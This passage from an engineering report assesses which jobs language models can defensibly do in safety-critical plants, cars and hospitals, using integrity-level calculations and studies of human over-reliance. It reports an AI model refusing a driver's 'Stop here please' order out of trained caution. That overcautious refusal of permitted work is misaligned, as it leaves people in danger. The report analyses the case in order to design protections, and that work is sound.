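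*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) also grades the use of generative AI rather than the path to the code. It combines four levels of autonomy with three levels of impact. It rates checking requirements for consistency as low risk, while generating them automatically is medium risk and needs explicit validation by people.

That validation can't be automatic, because no complete list of hazards exists to compare the draft with. The research on such uses is also thin. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers published since 2023:

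| Task | Papers | Discussion without a full implementation | Mainly prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing how each part can fail | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Safety cases and objections to them | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| STPA, Leveson's method | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| General safety analysis | 11 | 5 | 3 |

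Only 18 of the 90 studies relied mainly on retrieving documents or on further training of the model, and another eight on structured databases of safety knowledge. The studies found that models quickly produce useful candidates but miss rare hazards, repeat themselves, leave assumptions unstated and suggest weak countermeasures. Many studies used public examples, which the models may have seen in training, so the results could overstate the models' ability. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose linking every generated item to a source document and having an expert approve it, but have only outlined how to evaluate this.

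A language model can also write a convincing argument for a safety case whether or not the evidence supports it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA reviewed proposals to have models write or assess such arguments, and judged the published evidence too weak to justify relying on models for either task. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models still need to be evaluated on these tasks.

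Some teams try to make part of the work checkable. Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, had a language model read a car's decision-making code and draw up the sequence of events it would cause. A conventional program then compared the sequence with rules, such as one that allows the car to accelerate only before it detects a pedestrian. They illustrated this with three faulty emergency-braking scenarios, including one in which the car accelerates towards the pedestrian. The rules apply only to the model's description of the code, so if the model leaves out the acceleration, the check passes and the car still accelerates. A proof about the compiled program avoids this problem because it applies to the program itself.

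Engineers can estimate how many hazards are missing from a list. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant's experts find 30 hazards, a model working separately finds 28, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they have found 34. The model found 24 of the experts' 30, or 80 percent. If the two searches were independent, the model's 28 should also be about 80 percent of all the hazards, which gives a total of 35, with one still unfound. But experts and models both tend to overlook rare hazards, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate is worthless if the experts read the model's list before writing their own.

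Using the model as a critic is safer than using it as an author. In several of the papers reviewed by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, models look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. A poor objection wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, and a missed one leaves the safety case no worse than before, unless engineers shorten their own review because the model found nothing. Under DO-178C, a checking tool used on the two most critical classes of software must meet the stricter TQL-4 instead of TQL-5 if developers use its results to justify skipping other work.

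## Which jobs a conversational model can defensibly be given

A model that drafts a proof or criticises a safety case has finished its work before the plant starts up. Other jobs need the model while the equipment is running. Five of them, in rising order of how much safety depends on the model, are:

| Job | Example | What has to meet an integrity level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated convenience feature | Choosing music in a car | The separation from the driving software | Defensible |
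| Advice to a trained person | Suggesting the cause of an alarm | The person's whole response, if the safety case claims credit for it | Defensible if the person can check the advice against other information |
| Translating speech into commands from a fixed list | Setting the mixing tank's temperature | The protection behind the model | Defensible with a check on every command and a separate stop button |
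| Planning or direct control | Supervising a plant, steering a car | The model, unless something simpler can prevent the accidents it could cause | Defensible for slow decisions above conventional controls, rarely for direct control |
| The safety function itself | Tripping the reactor | The model | Not defensible |

### A segregated convenience feature

The music assistant needs no integrity level, so engineers only have to test whether it is useful. The hypervisor that separates it from the braking software needs the highest integrity level of anything it protects, and engineers can obtain strong evidence of isolation, such as the proofs for seL4. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, similarly allows people to use ordinary tools without a formal process where the risks are low and anyone can easily judge the output.

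One argument against even this job is that it can distract the driver. A driver who looks at the screen for two seconds to correct a misheard song title covers 56 metres at 100 km/h, and a hypervisor does not prevent this. The job can also grow. An update may let the assistant explain warning lights, which makes it an adviser. In a plant, a model that summarises the shift log on an isolated computer is no longer just a convenience once the next shift reads the summary instead of the log. These are good reasons to restrict the assistant's subjects and reclassify it after each update, but not to ban it.

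### Advice to a trained person

Suppose a pressure alarm sounds and a model tells the operator that a cooling pump has probably failed. If the safety case doesn't rely on the operator's response to reduce risk, bad advice is still another possible cause of an accident, and analysts have to estimate how often it could lead to one. If the safety case does rely on that response and the operator depends on the model, the model is part of the safety function, as an alarm summary would be.

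Even when a plant claims a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for an alarm, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires it to manage that alarm more strictly than an ordinary one, with extra documentation, training and testing.

For safety-related alarms, HSE also cites industry guidance that the written response procedure should be "simple, obvious and invariant". Advice that a model writes anew each time is not invariant, but the plant could have the model find and display an approved procedure instead.

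Plants can lose the credit easily. Slides by HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, list three situations in which HSE would refuse it:

- The operator acts through a valve or switch that belongs to another layer of protection.
- The operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

A model that reads the control system's sensors and shows its advice on the same screen gives the operator no independent information.

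The alarm's hardware also limits the credit. In example calculations from *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, the hardware adds 0.045 to the failure probability if it is ordinary control equipment and 0.024 if it is SIL-rated. Adding the usual 0.1 for the operator to the first figure gives about 0.145, a risk reduction factor of only seven. With SIL-rated equipment and an exceptionally well-supported operator, who fails once in 100 demands, the factor is about 29.

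### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Those figures are for people responding to an alarm. People seem to be much worse at noticing that a plausible suggestion is wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often a model's advice changed people's answers. Feedback on the correct answers made participants rely less on bad advisers, but a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people who were initially unsure 61 percent of the time. The figure fell to 21 percent, not significantly above chance, only among initially very confident people who had received feedback. Without feedback, models changed 89 percent of low-confidence answers and 44 percent of high-confidence ones.

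A checker who accepts 61 of every 100 bad suggestions reduces errors by a factor of about 1.6, far short of 10. The participants were not plant operators, so an engineer cannot use 1.6 in a risk calculation. But an operator facing an unfamiliar upset is also likely to be unsure, and may not learn whether the advice was right until it is too late.

In a plant, "I don't know" is often a safe answer, because it leads the operator to call a colleague or stop the batch. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated that answer. Participants replaced it with answers that were more often incorrect, and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but still admitted uncertainty far less often than people without AI.

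A plant can act on these findings by asking operators to record their own judgement before they see the model's advice, and by telling them promptly how each case turned out. It can also measure how often they miss errors by planting wrong suggestions in simulator training. If operators catch 29 independent, realistic errors in a row, that supports a miss rate below one in ten. Assuming such a rate because the operators are experienced is not defensible. Al-Refai and colleagues found inadequate human oversight of AI agents in all four engineering fields they surveyed, which suggests that few projects handle this oversight well.

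A fallible adviser may still be worth using, because people also make mistakes alone and may make fewer with its help. Medicine has the clearest evidence for and against this.

### A diagnosis assistant in a hospital

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. Software is in Class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B if the possible injury is not serious, and Class C if the injury could be serious or fatal. The manufacturer assumes the software will fail, then considers which safeguards outside it would prevent the harm. The classes therefore resemble aircraft levels more than SILs, and they set no failure rate.

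Suppose a hospital's assistant reads patients' notes and suggests diagnoses. If it suggests indigestion for a heart attack and the doctor agrees, the patient may die. The assistant is in Class C unless something outside it reliably prevents that outcome. Class C requires a documented detailed design. The assistant's manufacturer can write one for its own program, but not for a language model it buys from another company. For bought-in software, the manufacturer has to specify what it needs the software to do and review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. That review will find little if the supplier publishes only general benchmark scores.

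The doctor is the obvious outside protection. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 percent with a language model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6 percent of the time. The physicians therefore failed as a check on the model in about 35 percent of these cases, which is a risk reduction factor of less than three.

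Citations weakened the physicians' check on the model. When a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, physicians who had been right resisted it 35 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent without such support. Citations also helped physicians who had been wrong to accept correct advice, which they did 77 percent of the time instead of 34 percent. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have approved the source because the answer had already convinced them.

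Training does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to one group. About 70 percent of participants used the suggestions, and the group given flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

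The gain of almost 12 percentage points is a serious argument for the assistant, because withholding the assistant would also leave some patients with a wrong diagnosis. A hospital can defend using it as a second opinion after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. The hospital's evidence should come from doctors working with the model, and every patient with chest pain should have a heart tracing and blood test whatever the model suggests. Those tests could be a reason to lower the software's class, but on these figures the expectation that a doctor will notice the model's mistakes is not.

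### Translating speech into commands from a fixed list

At the mixing tank, a model could turn speech into one of twelve commands, which an ordinary program would check against the machine's state. The model needs no integrity level if the protection behind it can handle every command it might send.

A short list of commands makes that condition easier to verify. With 12 commands, the model can confuse each one with any of the other 11, for 132 possible mix-ups, or fail to send it, for 12 possible omissions. Engineers can consider each of these 144 errors in every relevant state of the machine without knowing how often the model makes them. Commands that include values such as temperatures add more possible errors, but the program can limit each value to a range.

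However, the program cannot check a command that never arrives. If the operator says "stop" and the model doesn't respond, the stirrer keeps turning. The operator therefore needs a stop button that works without the model.

In June 2026, Feakins and colleagues tested a chain of this kind in which nothing checked the commands. They used Talk2Drive, open-source software for controlling a car by voice. Whisper, a speech recogniser, writes down what the driver says. A language model then picks a prepared script, which operates the car. The researchers worked in a test environment rather than on the road. For each of four models, they spoke 30 orders into a laptop, ten each for highway driving, intersections and parking, and compared the scripts with the choices of simple keyword rules:

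| Model | Average response | Longest response | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the model alone | 105.1 seconds | 19 of 30 (63%) |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 86 metres in 3.1 seconds and 2.9 kilometres in 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues consider models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 3 Flash, unsuitable for the task. They gave up on a larger one, Gemini 3 Pro, because it took too long.

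When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three models chose the script for stopping.

Some errors began with the speech recogniser. In Claude's run, the recogniser produced no text for an order to slow down and move to the right lane, and the model chose a lane change to the left. In Gemini's run, the recogniser reduced an order to wait for an oncoming vehicle to the word "you". The model correctly chose to stop, but the transcript gave no basis for that choice. A few lines of code that reject an empty transcript would have prevented the lane change.

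The agreement scores are weak evidence of whether the models were right. The keyword rules mapped "Please speed up" to a left lane change. All four models did the same and got credit, whereas a model that accelerated would have lost a point. Because the researchers spoke the orders live in every run, the models also received different transcripts of the same order.

Thirty orders are too few to estimate rates. A model that refused none of them could still refuse up to 9.5 percent of similar orders, at 95 percent confidence, and the gap between 17 and 21 agreements could easily be chance. Feakins and colleagues present the results only as proof that such failures can happen. The results are also weak evidence about refusals by current models, because the refusal came from a model that was already years old and the test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.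 The test is still good evidence for fitting a stop button, which is needed even if refusals have become rare.

Voice control of the tank is defensible with that button and the check on every command. The strongest objection is that the check still lets through values that are permitted but wrong, such as 36 °C instead of 40 °C. Reading the value back to the operator would catch some of these errors, but the experiments on advice suggest that people will confirm many wrong values.

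### What the assistant's mistakes demand of the reactor's trip

Wrong commands can also bring the reactor closer to its pressure limit. In the original calculation, cooling failures occurred 0.05 times a year, and the trip could fail with a probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. Suppose the plant installs a similar assistant on the reactor, claims no credit for the check on its commands, and expects its mistakes to raise the total to 0.5 dangerous upsets a year. The relief valve still fails once in 100 demands, so the trip may fail with a probability of at most

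0.000001 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0002,

which is SIL 3. The trip has to be ten times as dependable, although the model is not part of it. HSE expects designers to consider any ordinary system whose failures can increase the demands on a safety system, and to keep the two separate and independent.

Even a very good assistant can have this effect. If operators give it 20 orders a day, or 7,300 a year, an extra 0.45 upsets a year means one harmful mistake in about 16,000 orders. To keep the trip within SIL 2, the total must not exceed 0.1 upsets a year, which allows the assistant 0.05 a year, or one harmful mistake in 146,000 orders. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 438,000 orders without a harmful mistake, or 60 years of normal use. In any case, so low a rate cannot be claimed for ordinary control equipment, for which the limit is 0.088 dangerous failures a year.

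The plant could buy a SIL 3 trip, which usually means duplicating some of the hardware, or it could build the command check to SIL 1, independent of both the assistant and the trip. If the check misses one harmful command in ten, the assistant adds 0.045 upsets a year instead of 0.45, which brings the total to 0.095. The trip can then have a failure probability of up to 0.00105, just inside SIL 2. This second option works only if the check's rules cover the commands that cause overpressure.

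### Planning and direct control

A model that plans or controls movement can make too many different errors to fit on a short list. If nothing simpler can prevent the resulting accidents, the model itself has to meet the required integrity level, which for a car's brakes is Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D.

Current models are far from that kind of dependability, even in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

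Performance varied by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine and left it there. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of dependability, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

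Whether an attempt succeeds does not show whether it was safe. A dish left on the table counts as a failure but hurts nobody. The success conditions for the dishwasher task cover only where the dish ends up and whether the hands have let go, so an attempt could meet them even if the arm would have hit someone on the way.

Anthropic found in 2026 that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. This favours giving models planning jobs rather than direct control. Alexander considers direct control of medical treatment, or of a car from spoken instructions, potentially "extremely dangerous". He wants laboratory research, cross-industry standards and specialised methods of safety analysis to come first.

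Rapid progress is the best reason to expect this verdict to change. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specifically for the job. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* lists slow responses and lower reliability as current limits for safety-critical uses, and predicts that both will prove surmountable.

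Playground reports a more than ninefold increase in relative capability over those three months. That figure compares systems with one another and is not a success rate. But if the odds of success in the humanoid test also rose ninefold every three months, GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 percent would become 93 percent after three months and 99.9 percent after nine. At ten tasks an hour, the robot would then fail once every 100 hours. Even if only one failure in 100 could injure someone, the rate of such failures would be 10⁻⁴ an hour, ten times the SIL 1 limit. So the robot could become very useful within a year and still need separate protection around people.

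Some equipment already has that protection. A factory can let a model drive a robot inside a locked cage if opening the gate cuts the power, because the gate switch keeps people safe whatever the model does. Letting a model plan is defensible in more settings, as long as its decisions can wait several seconds, conventional controllers carry them out, and an independent system can handle the worst plan it could produce. Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant had that arrangement. Direct control by a conversational model is not defensible for a car in traffic, because the car has no cage and its protection system would have to recognise other vehicles and people.

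### The safety function itself

A model that trips the reactor would have to meet SIL 2 itself. The plant could freeze an open-weight model and run the 1,497 failure-free tests that the trip's target requires, but it would still have no recognised way to show that the model is sufficiently free of systematic failures. The one-line pressure comparison avoids this problem.

Simple sensors, such as pressure switches, cannot detect some dangers. For example, a worker may report a strange smell near pump four over the radio, or go silent mid-sentence. A model monitoring the radio might recognise these signs and sound the evacuation alarm. If it caught seven of every ten warnings that people would have missed, leaving it out could lead to deaths.

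The plant can install the listening model as extra protection at usage level C, like the forklift's AI brake, without making it the safety function. The model could not silence other alarms, and the plant would not remove a gas detector or a patrol because of it. False alarms must also be rare enough that workers believe the real ones. With one real danger a year and one false alarm a week, only one alarm in 53 would be real, and workers would soon learn to ignore them.

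### What the supplier can show and what the deployer must show

The supplier of a model holds some of the evidence that these jobs require, and the company that deploys it has to produce the rest. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for the supplier's side, which concerns the general model wherever people use it, for example whether it explains how to make bombs or could evade human control. "Downstream" safety concerns one system in its setting, such as a car on particular roads in particular weather.

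For the mixing tank, the two companies might divide the work like this:

| Question | The supplier can show | The deployer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is running? | Fixed version numbers and advance notice of changes | That its tests cover the installed version |
| How often is it wrong? | Results on general tests | Results on the plant's own orders |
| How long does it take? | Response times on stated hardware | That the tank stays safe while the model is answering |
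| What does it refuse? | The kinds of request it declines | That a refusal cannot prevent a stop |
| What could happen? | The model's known weaknesses | The tank's hazards and the protection against them |

A model can do well on general evaluations and still be far less reliable than a specific application requires. McDermid and colleagues contrast the results of model evaluations with safety targets of around one failure in a million. Even if a general test resembles the model's job, a model that passes 99 percent of it fails 10,000 times as often as such a target allows.

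The two kinds of safety can also conflict. Suppliers train models to decline doubtful requests, which makes them safer for the public. Feakins and colleagues attribute the model's refusal to obey the order to stop to this kind of caution, which is a hazard in a moving car.

McDermid and colleagues also ask whether engineers could judge a model's safeguards by looking for common-cause failures. For example, the same model has to apply a supplier's refusal training and a plant's system prompt, so a single confusing order could defeat both, even though they may look like two barriers.

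Another of their ideas is a modular safety case, in which one company's argument becomes part of another's. It would work like a temperature transmitter's safety manual. The supplier might claim that a named version returns a valid command within two seconds for 99.9 percent of English orders of up to 50 words, on specified hardware. The plant could use that claim only if its operators' orders and its computer met those conditions. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that developing general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are designed for a specific context. Suppliers may therefore find such claims hard to support.

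A deployer that gets no usable claim from its supplier can still justify the fixed-list interface. It has to assume that the model may send any listed command at any time, as often as the connection allows, or may fail to send a command when the operator needs one. It then has to show that the tank's other equipment keeps people safe in each case.
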